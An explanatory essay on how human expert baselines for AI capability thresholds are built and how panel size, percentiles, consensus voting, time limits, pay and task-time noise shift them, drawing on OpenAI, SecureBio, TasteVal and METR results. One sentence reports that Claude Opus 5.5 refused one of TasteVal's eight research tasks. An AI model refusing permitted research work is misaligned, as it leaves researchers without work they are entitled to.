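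The number of questions each virologist answered therefore matters, but OpenAI does not give it when describing the panel in either the July or the September card. SecureBio writes in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that experts are "often assigned a subset of questions" and do not complete the whole evaluation. SecureBio is describing its question-and-answer tests in general, and it does not say how large the subsets are.

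In that assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent on World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of 96 questions on rare, highly specialised knowledge. It outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, a person who answers two questions can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. An expert who would get half of the full test right has a one in four chance of getting both questions correct. SecureBio reasonably places the model in the 100th percentile anyway, but if the baseline had been the panel's highest score, those two answers might have determined it.

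Wu measured the distortion in a more realistic simulation, in which 2,000 students of varying ability took a 20-question test. The true variance of their abilities was 1.00, but the variance of their individual estimated abilities was 1.30 or 1.46, depending on the estimation method. The estimated average was correct to within a hundredth of a unit. The true 20th percentile was −0.84, and the estimates were −0.94 and −0.97. Wu reported percentiles only up to the median, but the simulated population was symmetrical, so the estimated 80th percentile should be too high by about the same amount. A line drawn at that estimate would fall at about the true 83rd percentile.

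That error is much smaller than the one in the panel of identical virologists, because the students differed greatly in ability and chance accounted for less of the spread. Wu found that the estimated variance was roughly twice its true value in a three-question test. This bias shrinks with more questions but not with more people, so money a developer spends on reducing one of the two kinds of error does little to reduce the other.

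A threshold set too high is also more dangerous than one set too low, because a model that already matches the real 80th-percentile expert may still score below the threshold.

### How school surveys use short tests

National and international surveys of schoolchildren face the same difficulty, and they deliberately give each child a short test. *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments* (Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez, 2024) describes how this works in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which measures what American students know. Its eighth-grade mathematics assessment has about 150 questions, which would take a student around five hours, so each student spends about an hour on a sample of them. The organisers report only the distribution of ability in large groups, never individual scores.

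They also estimate percentiles from a statistical model of each student's ability instead of from raw scores. The model produces a range of abilities that fit the student's answers, allowing for how hard those questions were. The analysts draw several random values, known as plausible values, from each student's range and use them to reconstruct the distribution for the whole group. In Wu's simulation, plausible values gave the correct 20th percentile to two decimal places, and recovered the variance almost exactly even from three questions per student.

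A developer with 12 or 36 experts can't simply copy this method. Wu's simulated survey had 2,000 students, and the model matched the true shape of the population. A dozen experts provide too little information about question difficulty or the spread of ability. Subtracting variances, as in the virology example, is a cruder correction, but it requires only the experts' scores and the number of questions each of them answered.

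Giving every expert the full test is simpler still. On the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, an expert whose true rate is 36.4 per cent would have a measurement error of about 3.9 points. With a spread like the virologists', this would raise the 80th percentile by about half a point. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because the questions come in threes about the same protocol. A scientist who has never used that protocol may well miss all three, so the 156 questions provide less information than 156 unrelated ones would. At ten minutes a question, the full test would also take each expert 26 hours, so a developer might understandably split the work.

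### Panels that are not random samples

The standard error and the ranked-score interval both assume that the developer draws experts at random from the reference population and that their scores are independent of one another. School surveys come fairly close to random sampling. According to Jewsbury and colleagues, the organisers define the population unambiguously and then draw a representative sample from it, often in several stages. Expert panels mostly consist of people who were reachable and agreed to take part, and none of the intervals above account for the resulting bias.

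Correlation between experts' scores increases the real error of the panel's average, even if the panel is unbiased. If a panel has three scientists from each of four laboratories, and colleagues' scores have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1.6 times what the formula for independent experts gives. The 12 scientists are then equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones. If colleagues always get the same score, the panel is equivalent to only four independent experts, and the chance that all 12 score below the true 80th percentile is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent if they were independent.

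A few departures from the assumptions help. When a panel includes a sizeable fraction of the reference population, its average is more precise than the formula implies. For 36 experts drawn from a field of 300, the standard error is about 6 per cent smaller. Developers can also improve on a simple random draw by recruiting a fixed number of people from each relevant specialty, which prevents chance imbalances such as ten bacteriologists and two virologists. Even with tied scores, which are common on short tests, the ranked-score interval contains the true percentile at least as often as stated, provided it includes its two end scores.

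These gains are modest, and they require a list of the population or at least a good idea of its make-up. Without either, a developer can still calculate an interval, but should treat its width as a minimum. For TroubleshootingBench, that interval already extends from the worst score on the panel to the best.

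## Average, percentile, consensus or best expert

After a panel takes a test, the developer must reduce the scores to one number. The mean or median describes a typical expert, and a high percentile describes a strong one. A consensus baseline describes a committee that votes on every question. A best-attempt baseline describes the most successful person the developer found. These figures can differ by more than 20 points even when the same people take the same test.

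### Several lines from one panel

OpenAI has published three expert baselines for its tacit-knowledge test. The *o1 System Card* (2024) gives a median expert score of 57 per cent and a consensus score of 80 per cent. The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini adds that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63 per cent. A model that scores 70 per cent therefore does better than most individual experts but worse than their pooled answers. Every model with results for this test in the o1 card scored between the median and the consensus.

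Probably no expert came close to 80 per cent alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so the six-point gap between them implies a standard deviation of about seven points. That would put the consensus score more than three standard deviations above the median, and fewer than one expert in a thousand would reach it.

| Test | Median | 80th percentile | Consensus |
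|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 57% | 63% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42% | 54% (July 2026) | 57% (December 2024), 54% (April 2025 and March 2026) |

The ProtocolQA row has dates because OpenAI's labels changed. The consensus score was 57 per cent in the o1 card and 54 in the o3 card, although the median stayed at 42 and both cards describe a panel of 19 PhD scientists. OpenAI still called 54 per cent the consensus in its GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, but its July card calls the same figure the 80th percentile and does not explain the change. The two statistics could coincide, but it seems more likely that one label is wrong. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that scores 54 per cent has matched a strong scientist or a committee of 19.

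The virology test's 22.1 per cent figure was similarly relabelled, from the median in March to the mean in July. That change probably matters less, because the mean and the median are close unless the scores are lopsided, as when a few people do exceptionally well. If eleven experts score 20 per cent and a twelfth scores 68, the median is 20 and the mean is 24. A developer who wants to describe the ordinary expert should prefer the median in that case.

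Averaged over many panels, the mean is the same for 12 experts as for 120, and the median barely changes.

A percentile baseline can shift slightly because the developer has to pick one person from a short ranked list. Over many random panels, the expert ranked *r* from the bottom out of *n* is, on average, *r*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the reference population. The tenth of 12 is therefore at the 77th percentile, the 16th of 19 at the 80th, and the 29th of 36 at the 78th. These shifts are much smaller than the sampling error of any one panel.

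### How a consensus grows with the panel

A consensus baseline can rise steadily as the panel grows, even if no member is any better than before. Suppose that every question has two options, that each expert has the same chance *p* of answering any question correctly, and that the experts make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

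*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each expert is right 57 per cent of the time, the median on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, a majority vote of three experts is right about 60 per cent of the time. With eleven experts the figure is about 68 per cent, and with 101 it is about 92 per cent. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. When each expert is right less than half the time, adding experts makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 43 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 40 per cent of the time and a majority vote of eleven only 32 per cent.

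When a question has several options, wrong votes can split among them, so the right answer can win with fewer votes. The tacit-knowledge test has four options per question. If wrong answers fall evenly on the other three and ties are broken at random, three experts who are each right 57 per cent of the time reach 67 per cent by vote, five reach 77 per cent and seven reach 84 per cent. OpenAI's consensus score of 80 per cent is about what five to seven independent experts would reach. If the panel was much larger, its members must have tended to miss the same questions.

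Experts usually miss the same questions, because some questions are harder than others and because people in a field learn from the same textbooks and supervisors. This can cancel the gain from majority voting. For example, if each expert taking a two-option test has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 34 per cent chance on the rest, the average score is 57 per cent. A panel of three scores 58 per cent by majority vote, and a panel of eleven scores 56 per cent, slightly worse than a single expert. As the panel grows further, its score approaches 50 per cent, because the majority becomes almost certain to get the easier questions right and the harder ones wrong.

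A large panel's consensus score is therefore close to the share of questions on which the right answer is the most popular one in the profession. A panel of five may score well above or below that share. A developer who uses a consensus baseline should publish the number of voters, so that readers can judge how much the baseline might change if a few more experts voted. OpenAI has not published this number for the tacit-knowledge test.

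When experts write their own answers, finding the consensus requires someone to decide which differently worded answers count as the same, and a strict reader would find fewer matches than a lenient one. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the median expert was right on only 42 per cent of questions, yet the consensus was right on at least 54 per cent. This is possible because wrong answers to an open question tend to scatter, so the right answer can be the most common even if only a few experts give it. OpenAI does not describe how it matched answers in the cards that report the consensus. The matching may account for some of the drop from 57 to 54 per cent.

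### The best of a small group

Adding a person to a panel can raise its highest score but cannot lower it. With two experts, the higher score equals their average plus half the difference between them. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that difference averages 2σ/√π, so the best of two lies on average σ/√π, or 0.56 standard deviations, above the population mean. Larger panels require numerical calculation. The last column below shows the results for a population like the virologists, with a mean of 22.1 per cent and an estimated standard deviation of 11 points.

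| Experts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average standing of the best expert | Expected best score on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67th percentile | 28% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75th percentile | 31% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83rd percentile | 35% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91st percentile | 39% |
| 36 | 2.12 | 97th percentile | 45% |

The best of four experts stands at the 80th percentile on average, so with fewer than four, "best expert" tends to be a lower standard than "80th-percentile expert". The best of two is often fairly ordinary, and their score is noisy, with a standard error of 0.83σ, because a single strong or weak recruit can change it substantially.

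Large panels have the opposite problem, since one person's lucky result can set the baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card summarises SecureBio's finding that the model outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge, excluding one who had answered only two questions. The comparison is impressive if SecureBio tested many experts and each answered many questions, but much less so otherwise.

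A developer can make a baseline less dependent on one person by using the top few answers. For the o1 system card, OpenAI asked 46 biologists to compare model answers with expert answers to long questions about biological risk. It drew each expert answer at random from the three highest-scoring answers by experts with internet access. The version of o1 without safety training won 75 per cent of the comparisons on accuracy, where 50 would mean parity. Three answers give a steadier baseline than one, but their quality still depends on how many experts wrote answers.

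### TasteVal and the best attempt in AI research

The most detailed recent use of a best-attempt baseline comes from AI research. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured "experimental research taste", which is how well a person or model chooses experiments on a given problem and learns from the results. Its eight new tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them.

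The "Researcher", a person or a model, chooses each experiment and describes it in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, without being told whether the Researcher is human. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and take up to 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, with an average of three attempts per task and 24 in total. The best attempt on each task became its baseline.

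The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach their final score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the multipliers over runs and then over tasks, using the geometric mean because it suits ratios. They compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 first and then convert the result into expert units, because a direct comparison does not count anything a model does after passing the expert.

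| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half of the experts' computing, but its final results were only 14 per cent better, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. This can happen because research on a fixed problem tends to bring quick gains at first and slow ones later, so a model that reaches a good solution early saves many hours even if it then improves only slightly. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was almost unchanged, at 2.25, when Jaffe and Sherburn restricted everyone to the other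 seven.

The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because it sets the best of about three people against an average model run. It also doesn't account for cost. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary at $119 an hour, while an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. A laboratory could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result.

The experts may have been at a disadvantage in other respects. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions per attempt in the best expert runs, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts had left out details. Rejections used no computing time, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69 per cent between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten. The experts were evidently still learning to write instructions for the coding agent, which models do routinely.

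### What the TasteVal interval leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated sampling by redrawing from the data already collected. They drew tasks at random from their set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and then redrew the model's runs within each task. They repeated this 1,000 times, keeping the expert results fixed, and took the range that held the middle 95 per cent of the results.

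The interval therefore includes random variation in which tasks were written and in how the model's runs turned out. It also includes some of the variation from recruiting experts, because each task had its own experts. If the two or three people on one task happened to be weak, the model's multiplier on that task would be unusually high, and the extra spread between tasks would widen the interval.

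Resampling the tasks cannot reveal an error that they all share. Each baseline comes from the best of a very small group, so each is probably lower than the best of ten would be. If recruitment missed the strongest researchers because they were too busy or too expensive, it probably did so on all eight tasks. The interval from 1.15 to 4.37 shows that Opus 5.5 beat baselines made in this way, but not how it would compare with a larger group of experts.

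Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier depends on the baseline experts' skill and refer readers to a sensitivity appendix. The appendix varies the computing budget, the set of models, the rules for converting between references and the date at which progress sped up. The results hold up well. For example, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget of at least ten hours. But none of these checks changes which experts set the baseline, so the effect of their skill remains unmeasured.

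A rough calculation suggests that the choice between an average and a best expert could make a large difference. Jaffe and Sherburn report wide variation between the human attempts but no standard deviation, so suppose that an expert one standard deviation above the mean needs half as much computing as an average one. The best of three experts would then be about 1.8 times as efficient as the average expert, and the best of ten about 2.9 times. Opus 5.5 would have a multiplier of about 4.1 against the average expert, 2.3 against the best of three, and 1.4 against the best of ten. Against the best of ten, the lower end of the interval would fall to about 0.7, so the model's lead would no longer be clear.

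The growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of baseline, because stronger experts would divide every model's multiplier by roughly the same factor and leave the trend's slope almost unchanged. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would overtake the experts only about two months later if the baseline switched from the best of three to the best of ten.

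Jaffe and Sherburn paid about $220,000 for 24 attempts. At the same price per attempt, testing ten people per task would cost roughly $730,000. Publishing every expert's result would be a cheaper improvement, since others could then recalculate the multiplier against the median or by leaving out each expert in turn.

### Which statistic suits which threat

The right statistic for a capability threshold depends on which actor the threshold concerns and whose help that actor lacks. OpenAI's High biology threshold concerns novices. A novice attacker cannot choose freely among virologists and would be lucky to get honest help from any of them, so a model that matches the median virologist already offers help the attacker could not otherwise get. This is a good argument for using the median, which is also more cautious because it sets a lower threshold.

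The argument for setting the threshold at the 80th percentile is that typical experts do badly on these tests. The average virologist got full credit on only 22 per cent of the questions, and a novice who relied on such advice might repeatedly ruin cultures. A higher threshold also produces fewer false alarms. However, the 80th-percentile virologist scored only about 31 per cent, so that expert's advice is not much more reliable.

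A consensus threshold suits the threat from novices poorly, since few novices can consult a group of experts. It is still defensible for the tacit-knowledge test, because someone with good contacts could put some of those questions to several specialists. But the consensus on that test is 23 points above the median, and a model could score below it while being more helpful than almost any individual expert.

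Committees seem more relevant to states and well-funded groups, which can hire several scientists. Even for them, voting is a strange model of teamwork, because the other members can outvote the one who has grown the virus before, and who in a real team would explain why they are wrong. The opposite assumption is that a team succeeds whenever at least one member knows the answer. On a two-option test, three independent experts who are each right 57 per cent of the time would then succeed on 92 per cent of questions, compared with 60 per cent by majority vote. Real teams presumably fall between those figures, depending on how well their members recognise a correct answer.

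Where the threat involves experts, as in OpenAI's Critical biology threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, a typical expert is too low a standard, because an expert gains little from a colleague who knows less. The best expert is the natural comparison, but the best member of a small panel is a weak substitute, because the top scorer among 12 ordinary PhD scientists is on average at the 92nd percentile of such scientists. A developer would do better to test a few recognised specialists and use their average score, which, unlike a top score, does not rise just because more of them take part.

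The case for a best-attempt baseline is stronger in AI research. A laboratory can try many ideas and keep only those that work, so its progress depends heavily on its best results. A novice growing a pathogen has fewer chances to recover from bad advice, so the usual quality of that advice matters more than its peak. The best of three is also a reasonable match for OpenAI's "highly performant mid-career research engineer", if that phrase means someone in the top quarter of the profession. Replacing Anthropic's entire research staff is a much harder test, because the model would have to make up for the loss of the best researcher among hundreds.

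## Time limits, tools, pay and preparation

A baseline also depends on the conditions the developer sets for the experts. A virologist would probably score higher with a free week, a good library and a bonus for correct answers than with one hour and a flat fee. These conditions are part of elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of a person or a model, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe them.

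The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) can work on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts at software tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience.

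### The time allowed

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning research problems that METR published in 2024. One problem is to make a training script run faster, and another is to turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a good chatbot. The human participants had eight hours per problem to get the highest score they could.

Whether experts or agents did better depended on the time budget. In METR's original results, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. A developer could therefore have announced that agents were far above expert level or well below it, depending on the time budget it chose.

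People need time to get oriented in a task. According to the summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, people accomplish little in the first two hours but keep improving after that, while agents make progress almost at once and later tend to get stuck in loops. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) finds a similar pattern more broadly, with agents solving many problems cheaply and then making little further progress.

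Newer models have passed the eight-hour standard. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for each RE-Bench problem at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the mark in 4 per cent of its runs and o3 in 40 per cent. Later data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page put Claude Opus 4.5 at 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 97 per cent. These pass rates do not show how Opus 4.6 would compare with people who had 32 hours, because the mark is based on only about eight hours of work.

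Agents can be short of time too. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when the time limit rose from 45 minutes to 180. Agents could find out how hard a draft task was for the other model only by testing it on that model, and 45 minutes left too little time to do this and adjust the task.

Whether the test-taker is told the time limit also matters. On *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long programming tasks, agents are not told how much time they have, which may affect how they divide it between searching, checking and tidying up. RE-Bench's human participants knew they had eight hours and could plan accordingly.

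### Search engines and AI assistants

METR's two main task sets had different rules about AI use. HCAST, the larger set, covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. They excluded attempts in which contractors had used forbidden AI tools, and METR recorded screens and sound to prevent cheating. RE-Bench participants could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the human scores.

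Whether experts should have AI assistance depends on the threshold. OpenAI's High biology threshold compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021, so the experts who set the baseline should work without a recent model. Otherwise, the baseline would partly measure that model and would rise whenever the experts got a better assistant. A new model could then be far more useful to a novice than any unaided virologist and still fall below the baseline.

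Ordinary web search existed in 2021, so the case for allowing it is stronger. It may make little difference on a test written to be hard to answer by searching, such as GPQA, where people from outside the field did badly despite having web access. It could help a lot on questions about published protocols. A developer could measure the effect by giving a browser to only half of the panel, but with a dozen experts, sampling error would probably obscure the effect.

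### Pay and the freedom to give up

On HCAST, each contractor tried to reach a target score. METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other contractors. Together, these bonuses encourage people to abandon hard tasks.

Suppose a contractor has spent five hours on a task and thinks three more would give a 40 per cent chance of a $300 bonus. Carrying on has an expected value of $40 an hour. If a new one-hour task offers a 90 per cent chance of $100, or $90 an hour, the contractor should switch, even though the harder task may be well within their ability.

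Something like this seems to have happened. Kwa and colleagues write that the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to better-paying tasks. In recordings, they saw contractors give up on tasks they seemed able to do, possibly because they were bored or interrupted. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

Hourly pay would remove the reason to quit, but it would reward slow work, which is a problem if the aim is to measure speed. For a test with a fixed set of questions, such as OpenAI's biology tests, the simplest incentive is a payment for each correct answer. A flat fee for the whole test rewards rushing, which would lower the baseline and cause a model to reach the capability threshold too early.

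### How human completion times become a measure of AI

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

METR first gives each task a length, *t*, from the human attempts. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

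*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The fit gives two numbers for each model. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half, because the expression in brackets is zero when *t* equals *h*. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.86 would succeed on about 77 per cent of half-hour tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80 per cent on tasks of about 24 minutes.

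The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts skew the completion times, and because it predicts model performance better. Ordinary averages would be about 25 per cent longer, according to METR (2026).

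METR leaves failed attempts out when it averages completion times. If two contractors finish a task in two hours and four hours, and a third gives up after six, the geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours. If the third would have needed at least six hours to finish, the mean for all three is at least 3.6. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial before it ends, can use such partial information. METR did not apply it because contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to models, such as losing interest.

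Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter, especially long ones, so a model's time horizon looks shorter too. If a threshold were based on that horizon, the model would cross it too late.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their curve to the contractors and got a horizon of around an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low. If it had been the human baseline, o3 would have exceeded it in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

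*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless uses these human success rates to define a different horizon, the task length at which the human and model success curves cross. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. The crossing point is very sensitive to how hard people try, because nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere. The figure in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* equals about 840,000 years. But according to an analysis quoted there, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

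### Noise in the human times

In March, METR (2026) estimated that about 80 per cent of individual attempt times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, so a two-hour task could easily appear to take 40 minutes or six hours. If three people complete the task, the geometric mean of their times should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in 80 per cent of cases. Many tasks have few successful attempts, however, and some have none. For those, a researcher estimates the length, and 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four.

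When estimates of task length are noisy, the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, just as the top scorers on a short test were probably lucky. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. A rough correction for noise would reduce recent horizons by about 30 per cent, bringing Opus 4.6 to about eight and a half hours. However, METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

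| Change in the treatment of human times | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average instead of geometric mean | Average times about 25% longer |
| Failed attempts count as minimum times | Longer tasks, by an unknown amount |
| Faster experts, such as top engineers at AI companies | Shorter tasks, by an unknown amount |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | Recent horizons 10 to 15% shorter |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Recent horizons perhaps 30% shorter |

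METR's published intervals are wide even though they leave out the error in the experts' times. In January, the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and the model's attempts. It treats the experts' times as exact, much as the TasteVal interval keeps the expert results fixed.

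The method is also running out of long tasks. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would be much harder. The link between human time and difficulty for models may be weaker outside software. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of everyday computer use, agents struggled with 44 per cent of the tasks that were supposed to be easy for people,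 partly because agents have difficulty reading and operating a screen.

### Contractors and people who know the code

People also work faster on familiar tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that contractors on tasks of five to 15 minutes spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A developer can reduce this overhead with practice tasks or paid preparation, as in TasteVal.

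Some knowledge takes much longer to acquire. Kwa and colleagues timed the staff who maintain METR's code as they fixed several real problems in it. The researchers then gave some of the same problems to outside contractors, and the maintainers scored the contractors' work from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 or more meant the maintainers could accept the work as it stood.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
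|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between five and 18 times as long. The sample is tiny, but the differences are too large to be mainly noise. The contractors often had to learn about a tool the code relied on, or refresh their memory of a statistical method. Models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. For instance, problem 11 required simple comments in ten files, and the three models that Kwa and colleagues tested never completed it in about 30 attempts.

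The contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer, and designs its main tasks to need little background knowledge.

A threshold in hours has to specify which of these people's times it uses. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model has a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours, and the contractors who timed the tasks took three times as long as insiders would have. A model with a horizon of 12 hours by the contractors' times crosses the threshold. With insiders' times, every *t* in the formula is a third as large. The model's successes and failures are the same, so the fitted *h* is also a third as large, which puts the horizon at four hours, half the threshold.

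| Times from | Length of a typical long task | Model's horizon | Over the 8-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 12 hours | 12 hours | Yes |
| Insiders | 4 hours | 4 hours | No |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons double every seven months over the long run. At that rate, a factor of three equals about 11 months of progress. METR saw horizons grow about sixfold in the nine months before January 2026, and at that rate the same factor equals five and a half months. The choice between contractors and insiders could therefore determine whether safeguards arrive one or more model generations earlier.

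The calculation is this simple only if contractors are slower by the same factor on every task. If they were slower mainly on long tasks, using insiders' times would also make the curve steeper. An uneven error can also change the apparent speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues found this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer would take. Contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four problems they attempted from the shortest category, which was under 15 minutes. The estimates were about right for the two problems they tried from a longer category. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so the low estimates shortened their horizons most. This may help explain why horizons on SWE-bench Verified appeared to double every 70 days, about twice as fast as on METR's own tasks.

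Insiders seem the better comparison for thresholds about automating AI research. To replace Anthropic's researchers, for example, a model would have to match people who know the company's code well, so a threshold based on contractors' times would be reached too early. Outsiders' times are often more appropriate for cyberattacks, since most attackers have never seen the inside of the network they break into.

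### Human times in cybersecurity

Tests of hacking ability often use challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The organisers record when each team succeeds, so a developer can get a human solving time for each challenge without recruiting anybody. Cybench, a 2024 collection of such challenges, rates difficulty by how long the first team took to solve each one.

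The first team's time is a best-attempt baseline, so it depends on how many teams entered. If teams varied as much as METR's contractors did, the fastest of ten would usually take less than a third as long as a typical team, and the fastest of 50 about a sixth as long. A challenge that the fastest of 50 teams solved in an hour and a half would then take a typical team nearly nine hours.

Other features of competitions affect recorded times in different ways. Teams practise for these events and care about winning, so they probably try harder than contractors do. If four team members work together for an hour, the record shows one hour, although the challenge may have taken four hours of labour. But a team may not start a challenge as soon as the organisers release it, so the recorded time may include time spent on something else.

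On balance, first-solve times probably make challenges look too short. Evaluators using a threshold based on what takes an ordinary security professional eight hours would then miss some models that meet it. Without a usable record, the alternative is an expert's estimate, which METR's experience with software tasks suggests can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

### Equal time, equal cost or the best conditions

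An hour of a person's time and an hour of a model's time cost very different amounts, even though giving both the same time limit seems fair. Assuming a human wage of about $144 an hour, Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth as much as a person would have. The cost gap in TasteVal was similarly large.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr therefore argues that total cost is the right basis for comparison when the question is whether AI could automate research. On RE-Bench, an agent can usually see its score as it works, so a simple program could run many short attempts and keep the best. This works only if somebody can easily tell which attempt is best, whereas a novice with 50 suggestions for rescuing a virus culture would have to try them in the lab.

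METR (2026) also considers money the more natural scale when people and agents appear on the same graph. In a separate note from July, METR (2026) proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent would make the same progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. This assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. If that stopped being true, there might be no budget at which their progress is equal, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined.

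METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work that went into other entries. It concluded that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave agents up to $10,000 each for computing and model use.

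The estimate of human cost is very uncertain. One contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and about ten minutes on his last. METR therefore recalculated the expenditure horizons with a lower and a higher human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
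| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

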